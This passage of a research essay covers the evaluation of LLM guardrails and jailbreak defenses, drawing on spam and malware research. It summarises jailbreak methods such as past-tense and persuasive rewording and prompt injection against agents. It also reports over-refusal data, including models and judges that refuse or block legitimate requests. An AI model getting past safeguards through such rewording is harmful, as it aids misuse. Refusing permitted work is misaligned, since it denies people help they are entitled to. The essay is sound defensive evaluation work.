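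The original requests were borderline. They came from harmless and controversial sets, and each model was tested on requests it had sometimes refused and sometimes answered in repeated trials. The rewriting changed the wording as well as the purpose, and Jordan notes that nobody has yet run the control that rewords the requests but still asks for instructions.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) uses this kind of control to study a different effect. Small models refused more often when a prompt began by claiming the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the claim barely changed the result for Llama, with 11 and 12 refusals of 200 for the lawyer claim, but for Apertus, another open model, refusals rose from 34 to 57.

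The past-tense study could have the same problem. A question about how people did something invites a general account, and a model that gives one may have answered a different, less dangerous request. Judges have to check whether the answer would help with the original aim, as Golchin and Wetter's judges did, not just whether the model refused.

### Two explanations

The simplest explanation for these failures is that models have learned to refuse prompts that contain certain words. The one-word swaps support this, particularly because they changed refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. But it can't explain the past-tense results, since changing the tense usually leaves the conspicuous words in place.

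Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed another explanation, mismatched generalization. Developers train a model on a wide variety of text, then train it for safety on a much narrower set of examples. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training never covered, such as text in an unusual encoding, and it answers them as it would any other request.

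Klerings and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this. In the data that developers used for the later training of three open models, 59–87% of the English prompts ended in a command and not a question. The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B from its base version with different safety examples and measured attack success over ten tries:

| Safety examples in training | Commands | Past-tense questions | Conditionals |
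|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 86% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 58% | 85% |
| Mixed forms | 23% | 10% | 8% |

They describe this as cutting the worst-case success rate from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for requests phrased as conditionals. After mixed training, plain commands had the highest success rate, at 23%. This also supports the explanation, because the mixed set contained fewer harmful commands than the original set, and the model became worse at refusing them.

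Narrow safety training doesn't by itself explain why models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but it can contribute. If nearly all the refusal examples are commands full of stock phrases, a model can learn to refuse by reacting to the phrases and the form of the sentence. It will then miss harmful requests without those features and refuse harmless ones that have them. Klerings and colleagues found signs that Gemma-2 2B responds to both the form of a request and its harm. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with commands, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form, but only 49–66% of the harmless ones it had answered.

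They also argue that models still detect harm when the wording changes but fail to act on it. The evidence for this is thin. A simple classifier on the models' activations told harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every form, but it was right only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Retests on newer models

The 2024 figures are too old to describe current chatbots, and the newer tests measure somewhat different things. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, May 2026) reported that past-tense requests still worked on three image generators and that the future tense was again less effective. The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's headline success rates are 67–100% for an attack that adapts to refusals, but one of its tables gives an average of 62% for that attack and 34% for a single rewording.

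Changing the format of a request affects some recent models much more than others. In one comparison from *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), which studies multiple-choice questions, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 1% to 12% of the time across seven test conditions, while attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded from 13% to at least 76% of the time.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) is the closest test on Anthropic's 2026 models. With one attempt and no feedback from the model, persuasive rewording succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Fixed ways of disguising text succeeded only 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, in roughly 50,000 attempts each.

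These are rates per attempt, so they look lower than the 20-try figures from 2024. With 20 independent attempts at each request, 3.00% could become as much as 46%, 0.42% as much as 8% and 7.63% as much as 80%. The true figures would probably be lower, because some requests hardly ever succeed even after many attempts. Even on single attempts, Fable 5.1 failed about 18 times as often as Fable 5, so a buyer should repeat the rewording test after every update, including minor ones.

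## Test in time order, as spam and malware research learned to do

A guardrail usually stays the same between releases, while the people trying to get past it keep changing what they send. Its score at release may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance six months later. Spam researchers ran into this problem more than twenty years ago, and malware researchers did later. Both came to use much the same method. They train a detector only on material from before some date, test it on later material and plot its performance over time.

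### What shuffled spam collections left out

Many early studies treated spam filtering as text classification, training a filter on part of a fixed collection of spam and legitimate email and testing it on the rest. Fawcett argued in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that filtering a live mail account is harder, because both the amount of spam and its content keep changing.

Spam's share of the email in research collections ranged from 16.6% to 88.2%, according to a survey that Fawcett cites. The share also varied within a single mailbox. One person who counted a month of incoming email found that spam made up between 32% and 90% of it, depending on the day.

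Swings of that size can change which filter is better. Suppose filter A catches 99% of spam but blocks 5% of legitimate mail, while filter B catches 95% and blocks 1%. On a day with 90% spam, A misclassifies 1.4% of all messages and B misclassifies 4.6%. On a day with 32% spam, A misclassifies 3.7% and B misclassifies 2.3%. Researchers could therefore recommend different filters depending on how much spam their test collections contain.

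The subjects of spam changed too. Fawcett took one archive of spam from 2002 and tested which words were unusually frequent in each week. Words such as "free" and "click" came back throughout the year, while the vocabulary of a bank-transfer scam spiked in a single week in spring. In April 2003, spammers sent a flood of advertisements for playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials. The campaign soon died down, and few of the words specific to it were useful for detecting spam afterwards. A random split puts messages from the same campaign in both the training data and the test, so a filter's score rises for recognising a campaign that will be over by the time the filter is in use.

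Spam changed partly in response to the filters. Once filters searched for particular words, senders broke up those words with punctuation or with code that mail programs did not display.

### Email in order of arrival

Cormack and Lynam tested filters on a real mailbox as its owner would have used them. For *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam took all 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004 and replayed them in order to eleven versions of six open-source filters. Each filter classified a message, was then told the right answer and moved on to the next. These are their estimates of the share of spam that five of the filters missed at the beginning and end of the eight months:

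| Filter | Missed at the start | Missed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, fixed rules only | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| SpamAssassin, learning component only | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| SpamAssassin, both, with corrections | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| SpamBayes | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| DSPAM | 7.0% | 0.2% |

The fixed rules could not learn, so Cormack and Lynam use them to measure how the spam changed. The rise from 7.7% to 11.4% suggests that spam became harder to detect. None of the filters that learned from corrections got noticeably worse.

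Both findings need qualification. The learning filters started with no training, so part of their improvement is what any classifier gains from more examples. They also received a correct label for every message immediately, which no real user would provide. For the fixed rules, Cormack and Lynam used the versions that were current in February 2004, six months into the period, so the rules' writers could already have seen spam like the early test messages. That would make the early miss rate too low and the rise too steep, which is the kind of error that testing in time order is supposed to prevent.

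The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search technology, turned this approach into a competition with its Spam Track, which ran from 2005 to 2007. According to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, the test software gave each filter one message at a time in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score for how likely the message was to be spam, and received the correct label only afterwards. The main measure was 1 − AUC as a percentage, so lower was better. The organisers also plotted this measure against the number of messages processed to show whether a filter was getting better or worse.

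Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, calls a user who corrects the filter immediately idealized. The 2006 track therefore added a version in which the label arrived 500 to 1,000 messages later on average, as if the user read email in batches every few days. Most filters did worse with the delay. *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2007) describes two versions added the next year, one in which some users never reported mistakes and another in which the filter could request only a limited number of labels.

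The delayed version of the 2007 public data is the closest to how companies use guardrails. It contains all 75,419 messages that one server received in three months, but according to Cormack and Lynam's page *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, it gives labels for only the first 10,000. A filter had to classify the other 65,419 without further corrections, like a guardrail that a company installs and does not update.

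Some of the track's email was private, and entrants never saw it. They submitted their filters, and the organisers ran them on the private messages. A company can likewise download a guardrail's weights, if they are available, and test it on customers' prompts without sending those prompts outside the company.

The organisers also looked for clues that would give away where a message came from. For the 2006 English collection, they combined legitimate messages found on the web with spam collected in May 2006, and rewrote the spam's headers so that it seemed to have reached the same people at the same time. They then ran two filters, read the words those filters had learned to rely on, and found a handful of giveaways, such as incorrect use of daylight saving time. A filter that relied on these would have scored well without learning anything about spam, like the classifiers in Fomin's study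 that could identify which dataset a prompt came from.

### Senders who respond to the filter

Replaying old email shows how a filter copes with past changes, but the senders were responding to the filters of their day, not the one being tested. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that methods for tracking gradual change do not solve this problem, because they don't allow for change that depends on the classifier itself.

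One study modelled filtering as a game between a filter and a sender, each facing its own penalties. The filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. The sender could add up to about 20 words to each message. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before the sender adapted and all 481 afterwards. False alarms stayed at 2 of 2,412 legitimate messages, so someone monitoring only false alarms would not have noticed the failure.

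Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the sender's best move. It missed 93 of the altered messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed before the attack. When the sender swapped words for synonyms instead of adding new ones, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164. These results are optimistic because each side knows the other's costs and the filter correctly predicts how the sender will behave. When both sides adapted over many rounds of added words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

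In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied a similar tactic on a much larger set of real email. They kept the data in time order, training two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled before May 1, 2004, and testing them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the following week. Both filters had a false-positive rate of 10%, partly because users had mislabelled some messages.

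On ordinary email, a maximum-entropy filter, which learns its word weights jointly, missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it was easier to defeat for a sender who could send it trial messages. Such a sender needed only 9 extra words to get half of the blocked spam past it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Without trial messages, the sender needed 149 words for the maximum-entropy filter and 112 for naive Bayes.

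One of their results shows that spammers had been adapting for some time. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found that worked. Their attacks reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much of the altered spam as they had originally blocked of the unaltered spam. In this test, however, the sender kept using the same list of 1,000 words after the filter changed. A real sender would look for new words, so the result depends on the filter's owner being faster, as Lowd and Meek acknowledge.

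### What random splits hid in Android malware

Malware researchers had a similar problem with their published scores, some as high as 0.99. To find out how much these scores depended on the choice of test data, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (*TESSERACT*, 2018) collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malware, close to most estimates of the real share. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out apps flagged by one to three.

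They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with the data split in four ways. The table gives F1 scores, with 10% malware in both training and testing:

| How the data were split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random across all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware in time order, harmless apps from a different period | 0.77 | 0.65 |
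| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

With a random split, the training data will probably contain a relative of nearly every malware family in the test, but in real use new families keep appearing. In the third row, a detector can score well by recognising how old an app is, for example from the Android functions it uses, because age and harm are correlated in the data.

Most of the drop in performance in the last row comes from missed malware. Over the two years, DREBIN's precision averaged 75% but its detection rate only 48%. For MaMaDroid, the averages were 77% and 20%.

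The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 reflects a smaller training set as well as the effect of time. The random split trained on nine tenths of all the apps, or about 117,000, while training on 2014 alone used fewer than 58,000. Pendlebury and colleagues don't report a random split with the smaller training set, so readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from having fewer examples.

A high share of malware in the test can hide the drop. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and testing, the two detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 in time order. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a collection with 86% malware.

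From these results they derive three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item. In symbols, time(sᵢ) < time(sⱼ) for each training item sᵢ and each test item sⱼ.
2. In each period of the test, the harmful and harmless items must come from the same dates.
3. The share of harmful items in the test must be close to their share in real use.

The first rule is easy to break by accident. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test, a classifier can train on newer attacks than the ones it is tested on. When AdvBench (2023) was left out, the training data still included HarmBench (2024), which is partly modelled on it. The classifier's high detection rate on AdvBench is therefore good evidence of how well it handles a new source, but a classifier built in 2023 could not have trained on HarmBench.

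### Area under time

A plot of monthly scores is the most informative result, but it is hard to compare many plots at once. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore summarise each one by its area under time:

AUT(f, N) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σₖ₌₁ᴺ⁻¹ (f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)) / 2

Here f is any measure between 0 and 1, such as F1 or the detection rate, f(xₖ) is its value in test period k, and N is the number of periods. The formula averages f over each pair of neighbouring periods, then averages the results. A detector that is perfect in every period scores 1.

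Suppose two guardrails have these detection rates in the five months after training:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail A | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Guardrail B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For A, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.90, 0.785, 0.66 and 0.54, so its AUT is 2.885 / 4, or 0.721. For B, the averages are 0.735, 0.725, 0.715 and 0.705, so its AUT is 0.720.

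The two guardrails have the same AUT over the full test, but the better choice depends on how long a buyer will keep each version. Over the first three months, A's AUT is 0.843 and B's is 0.730. A company that gets a retrained version every three months should prefer A, provided each new version starts out as well as the last. A company that expects to keep the same version for a year should prefer B. An AUT is only useful together with the length of the test, and it should be reported with the plot.

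Pendlebury and colleagues found a real case like this. Over 24 months, a deep-learning detector had an AUT of 0.64 for F1, ahead of DREBIN's 0.58 and MaMaDroid's 0.32, although DREBIN was better during the first few months. A buyer who went by the best scores in the original papers would have picked MaMaDroid, which aged worst.

AUT also gives every month the same weight, except that the first and last count half. If a month has only a few harmful items, its score will be noisy but still count as much as the others. Pendlebury and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 items per period. With 10% malware, about 100 of those would be harmful, so a detection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

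The same measure can show what retraining is worth. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained both detectors every month, using labels for the apps that the detector was least sure about. These are the AUTs for F1 over 24 months:

| Apps labelled in two years | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 709 (about 1%) | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 3,589 (about 5%) | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 7,189 (about 10%) | 0.796 | 0.656 |
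| 71,988 (all) | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, 709 in all, gave DREBIN more than half the improvement that labelling all of them did. By one estimate, an average company can label 80 apps a day, so those 709 would take about nine days of work spread over two years. Even with every app labelled, DREBIN stayed well below the 0.91 it scored on the random split.

### When the source matters more than the date

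A test in time order can still miss large failures if all the data come from one source. In March 2026, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto published *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, a study of Windows malware detectors across six public datasets. They trained one group of detectors on two of the datasets, EMBER and BODMAS, and a second group on those two plus ERMDS, a collection of about 107,000 files that includes malware disguised to make it harder to recognise. All the detectors work from a file's contents without running it.

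These are the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that had the best scores on the team's own test sets:

| Test files | Date of the files | Trained without ERMDS: F1, AUC | Trained with ERMDS: F1, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of its own training datasets | Varies | 98.3%, 0.998 | 98.1%, 0.998 |
| TRITIUM (ordinary malware) | 2022 | 98.2%, 0.998 | 98.1%, 0.998 |
| INFERNO (made with security testers' tools) | Not given | 92.3%, 0.977 | 93.0%, 0.984 |
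| SOREL-20M (ordinary malware) | 2017–2019 | 83.5%, 0.949 | 56.7%, 0.654 |
| ERMDS (disguised malware) | 2022 | 83.7%, 0.550 | Used in training |

Adding the disguised files to the training data cut the share of SOREL-20M malware that the detector caught from 35.5% to 6.0%, with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate. Performance fell less with other methods, but the best F1 among them on SOREL-20M still dropped from 85.5% to 69.7%. The detector's score on its own test set hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have thought the extra data harmless.

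Vieira and colleagues don't report a separate score on disguised files after training on them. If their mixed test set had the same proportions as the data they pooled, about a tenth of it came from ERMDS, and an F1 of 98.1% would mean the detector had learned to classify most of those files correctly. That would show only that it had learned to handle ERMDS, because nobody tested it on disguised files from another source.

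Before that training, the F1 of 83.7% on ERMDS made the detector look about as good there as on SOREL-20M. The AUC of 0.550 shows that it was barely better than guessing. The F1 is high because most of the files are malicious. If 76,662 of the 106,891 files are malware, a detector that flags everything gets 83.5%. (The paper appears to list that number as the harmless files, but an F1 of 83.7% and an AUC of 0.550 could not both be right if so few files were malicious.)

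Vieira and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences in source and date as well as to the disguises. The dates explain little of the poor result on SOREL-20M, because its files come largely from the same years as the training data, which run up to September 2020. TRITIUM's files are from 2022, later than anything in EMBER or BODMAS, yet the detector did as well on them as on its own test set. A buyer who tested only on TRITIUM would have concluded that the detector ages well and works everywhere.

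Some malware collections are too easy to reveal much about a detector. *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, by Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues, examined eleven academic datasets and found scores above 99%. The gap between simple and complex models was only 5.6 percentage points, even though one of the simple models decides by a single property of the file. A few dominant features separate much of the data, as with the stock phrases in AdvBench.

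### Running the test on a guardrail

The same procedure works for a guardrail, with a few additions.

1. Date every prompt by its earliest known appearance, not by the benchmark's release date. If several prompts are variants of one attack, give them all the date of the oldest.
2. Choose a cut-off date later than anything in the guardrail's training data. A buyer who doesn't know what the training data contain can use the date of the version's release.
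3. Collect harmful and harmless prompts from the same months and the same channels, in roughly the proportions of real use.
4. Fix the guardrail's version and threshold, and leave them alone for the whole test.
5. Calculate the detection rate and false-positive rate for each month, plot both and report the AUT with the number of months.
6. Repeat the calculation for each source of prompts separately.

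Suppose a company installs a guardrail released in March and wants to know in October whether it still works. It tests the guardrail on prompts from April to September. If it finds only 30 harmful prompts a month, it should combine them into two quarters of 90 each. It would need about 200 per quarter for a good chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, so it can reliably detect only larger changes.

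The test needs harmful prompts from beyond the guardrail's own alerts. Otherwise it would leave out every attack the guardrail missed, and the detection rate would be close to 100% however bad the guardrail had become. Cormack and Lynam had the same difficulty with 49,086 messages, too many to check carefully by hand. They ran several filters, had the mailbox's owner review every message where a filter disagreed with the current label, corrected the labels, and repeated this until no labels changed. A company could run several guardrails over a random sample of its traffic and have people review the disagreements. They should also read some of the prompts that every guardrail let through, because similar guardrails may all miss the same attack.

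A guardrail's performance can fall in later months for reasons other than age. The later prompts may be harder, or the company may have gained a new kind of customer. A guardrail with a different release date can serve as a control. If a newer one does not decline on the same prompts, age is the more likely reason.

### How far the comparison goes

Two lessons from spam and malware research should apply well to chatbots. People who want harmful answers change their wording when a chatbot refuses, just as spammers changed theirs. Data from different sources also differ in ways unrelated to harm, and the Porto team's results on SOREL-20M look much like the results for guardrails on left-out datasets.

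Prompts are harder to label reliably than emails or apps. The owner of a mailbox can usually say which messages were unwanted. For apps, Pendlebury and colleagues could use the verdicts of dozens of antivirus scanners, which tend to settle after about a year, but they still excluded the roughly 13% of apps in their source collection that only a few scanners flagged. Whether a prompt is harmful depends more on the policy, and annotators often disagree, as they did on WildGuardTest. If a company revises its policy during the test, or its reviewers become stricter, the detection rate can fall although neither the guardrail nor the attacks have changed. Reviewers should therefore label all the months together at the end, under one version of the policy and without seeing the dates.

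Leaving out the doubtful cases, as Pendlebury and colleagues did, would make the labels more reliable but the test easier. In a guardrail test, it could remove many of the most important prompts, such as requests with a harmful aim in a plausible setting.

Dated attacks are also much scarcer in AI safety than in spam or malware research. Every email carries the time of its delivery, and the public collection that Pendlebury and colleagues drew on has more than 8.5 million apps with timestamps. Most well-known guardrail benchmarks contain prompts that researchers or language models wrote for the purpose, so their dates show when someone built the dataset, not when attackers began to use a method. The best dated records are the logs of the companies that run chatbots. TREC's practice of bringing the filter to the data would help most with these logs, because they contain private conversations.

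The largest difference between spam filters and chatbot guardrails may be who reports mistakes. People who find spam in their inbox have a reason to mark it, and these steady corrections kept the learning filters in Cormack and Lynam's test from getting worse. But someone who tricks a chatbot into helping with fraud has got what they wanted and will not report it. Most complaints will come from people whose harmless requests were blocked. A company that retrains on these complaints alone will make its guardrail more permissive, and it will have no record of the additional attacks that get through unless it pays people to look for them.

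## Count false alarms at the threshold that will be used

The number of harmless requests a guardrail blocks depends partly on a threshold that its owner can change. Most classifiers give each prompt a score and treat any score above the threshold as "forbidden". A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more attacks through. One classifier therefore has many pairs of detection rate and false-positive rate, one for each threshold.

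Fomin's results include five such pairs for the same classifier, the one that works on Llama-3.1-8B's activations. All are for jailbreaks from datasets left out of training:

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Set to match Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| Set to match Llama Guard 3's | 3.0% | 55.6% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 59.5% |
| Set to match a language-model judge's | 4.4% | 62.7% |
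| 0.5 (the default) | 6.8% | 71.2% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these detection rates. AUC avoids the choice by covering all thresholds, but those include thresholds that would block half of all harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found detectors with a high AUC that caught few attacks of a particular type at a low false-positive rate.

### When harm is rare

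The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, also depends on how common harmful prompts are:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. With 71% detection and 6.8% false positives, the classifier raises 710 correct alarms and about 67,900 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are correct. At the stricter threshold of 0.9, it raises 595 correct alarms and about 37,000 false ones, so about 1.6% are correct.

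The stricter threshold misses 115 more attacks a day but flags about 31,000 fewer harmless prompts, or roughly 270 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. It is the better choice unless the company thinks one missed attack is worse than 270 false alarms. A missed attack could be that much worse if an alarm only makes the user confirm a payment, but probably not if the alarm ends the conversation.

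At 71% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.07% for half of the alarms to be correct. Few public tests are large enough to show a rate that low. If a guardrail flags none of n harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so a tester would need about 4,200 harmless prompts with no false alarms to establish a rate of 0.07%.

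Companies rarely know what share of prompts are harmful, and that share can change from day to day, as it did with spam. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. A defense that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only about 8% if 0.1% are. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. For example, the owner of an email agent could run the strictest check just before the agent sends money or customer data.

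### Why the threshold shifts on real traffic

Developers often score a sample of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that only, say, 5% of them exceed it. This controls the false-positive rate only on prompts like those in the sample. The 6.8% in Fomin's test is an average over five harmless datasets. At the same threshold, the classifier flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a set of curated instructions, and 17.4% of the Enron emails. The Enron figure is the better guide for an email agent, and at that rate a million harmless messages would trigger about 174,000 false alarms.

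Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from real chatbot users in the ToxicChat dataset. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless examples. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four chat models supplied the activations. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so little of the increase is due to chance. Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to 5%, but detection of some types of attack was poor.

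A threshold strict enough to produce no false alarms on a sample can still produce them on new inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested an agent guardrail at a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, raising the threshold to this level also cut detection from 11 of 19 harmful cases to 1.

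The largest shift comes from classifiers for combined images and text. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on one dataset, applied them to another, and found rates as high as 79%. Some thresholds carried over, but a company can't know in advance whether its own will. Resetting them on harmless data from the new source worked in every configuration, although the thresholds were set and checked on the same data.

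Choosing the threshold with the best F1 is also risky because false alarms lower F1 only slightly when many of the test prompts are malicious. Nearly half the prompts in Fomin's pooled data are malicious, and the best threshold there was 0.01, far below the default. On traffic with 0.1% harmful prompts, that threshold would raise even more false alarms than the 67,900 in the example.

### Two detectors and a judge

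At their default settings, the two injection detectors in Fomin's comparison failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks and flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Dividing the detection rate by the false-positive rate shows how much an alarm raises the odds that a prompt is an attack. ProtectAI's detector was about 1.9 times as likely to flag an indirect injection as a harmless prompt, and Deepset's was about 1.2 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless prompt. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, fewer than one in 500 alarms from either detector would be correct. ProtectAI's did much better on jailbreaks, catching 73.6%. Deepset's might be more useful at a higher threshold, so its result is a reason to avoid the default threshold, but perhaps not to reject the model.

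A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with instructions to label each prompt safe or unsafe. It has no threshold to adjust if it answers only yes or no, but changing the instructions changes both error rates. Fomin tried four versions with Llama-3.1-8B. The last column applies the precision formula to traffic in which 0.1% of prompts are indirect injections:

| Instructions to the judge | Indirect injections caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct alarms |
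|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Name indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Include three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

Naming the threat improved both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so better instructions can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. The security-analyst version had the highest detection rate but would be useless for an email agent, because it flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from BIPIA.

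Newer models face the same trade-off. In *SkillHarm* (2026), judges monitored agents step by step on 200 runs covering two kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% and 12% of the successful attacks but blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded. Sonnet 5 missed 36% and 44%, and blocked 26% and 14%. Some of the blocks in runs without a successful attack may have been reactions to failed attacks. Checking every step also gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly blocks 5% of steps, each independently of the others, would stop 40% of harmless ten-step runs.

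### Tests for over-refusal

Ordinary harmless prompts rarely reveal whether a defense overreacts to requests that only sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2023) was the first widely used test for this. It has 250 safe prompts, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *XSTest* attributes false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning models are too sensitive to certain words.

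By 2024, models such as Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) called XSTest too simple for these models. They had a language model write harmful requests and turn them into harmless ones that a chatbot might still refuse. Three other models then voted on which were safe. The resulting 80,000 prompts include a hard subset of roughly 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused.

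The hard subset exaggerates over-refusal in the models that helped select it, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge for the Claude family. Some of its prompts may also be harmful. The team estimates that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the number of prompts in the entire hard subset. Since models refuse harmful prompts more often, the hard subset probably contains a disproportionate share of them, and it counts each correct refusal as an error.

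Developers have started to train on these tests too. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used XSTest's 250 safe prompts to teach models the difference between harmful requests and ones that only sound harmful. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 93% of those prompts, compared with 66% after ordinary safety training. On OR-Bench, which they did not train on, the rate also rose, from 34% to 71%, but anyone who saw only the 93% would expect the model to refuse far fewer of the OR-Bench prompts than it did. Lu and colleagues correctly label XSTest as a test on familiar data.

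For commercial models, outsiders can see only the scores. When Jordan ran six production models on public test sets in August 2026, the models had little room left to improve on the classic over-refusal tests. Tuning to those tests could explain this, but so could a general improvement in the models. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation between models' XSTest results and their results on freshly generated prompts. If nearly every model does well on XSTest, the small differences that remain are mostly noise. Whatever the cause, a low refusal rate on XSTest is now weak evidence that a model rarely refuses other harmless prompts.

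In *RefusalBench* (2026), models refused 20% of legitimate biology research requests, and three models refused more than half of them. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the legitimate requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not correspond very well to risk.

Islam and colleagues' guardrail had a false-positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest, from which they inferred that it does not tend to over-refuse. That rate is 12 of 250 prompts, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and it is weak evidence about other prompts. The rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used. The results of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) imply that one guardrail's false-positive rate was 65 points higher on difficult harmless prompts than on ordinary ones, while another's was 9 points higher. A company should therefore use an over-refusal test to find out which harmless requests a defense blocks,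 and its own traffic to find out how often that will happen.

### Eighteen guardrails on one benchmark

The broadest recent comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), ran 18 guardrails on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and answers that four models produced in response. On prompts, PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1, 91.2, and the best balance of errors, missing 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagging 9.1% of safe ones.

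About 92% of PolyGuard's alarms in this test were correct, because 57% of the prompts were unsafe. If it screened a million prompts a day with the same error rates, and 0.1% of them were harmful, it would raise 904 correct alarms and about 91,000 false ones, so 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The mix also makes some of the F1 scores look better than they are. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of about 73, higher than Llama Guard 4 (66.5) or ShieldGemma 9B (60.5). Llama Guard 4 mostly missed unsafe content, while ShieldGemma 9B mostly blocked safe content. ShieldGemma 2B had an F1 of 49.4 and more false positives than misses. Together, these results imply that it flagged safe prompts more often than unsafe ones, which suggests a problem with the test setup.

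TRACE's safe prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so its false-positive rates are more realistic than most. But its unsafe prompts all come from S-Eval, and a guardrail could score higher by telling the two sources apart. One of the 18 guardrails, Octopus, was trained on S-Eval, so its F1 of 82.6 on prompts is not a fair test of transfer, although several others still scored higher.

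Checking answers as well as prompts adds false alarms. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best guardrail on answers, flagged 14.8% of safe answers. If a company also used PolyGuard on prompts, between 15% and 24% of harmless exchanges would trigger at least one alarm, depending on how often both guardrails flag the same exchange.

### A rule for comparing defenses

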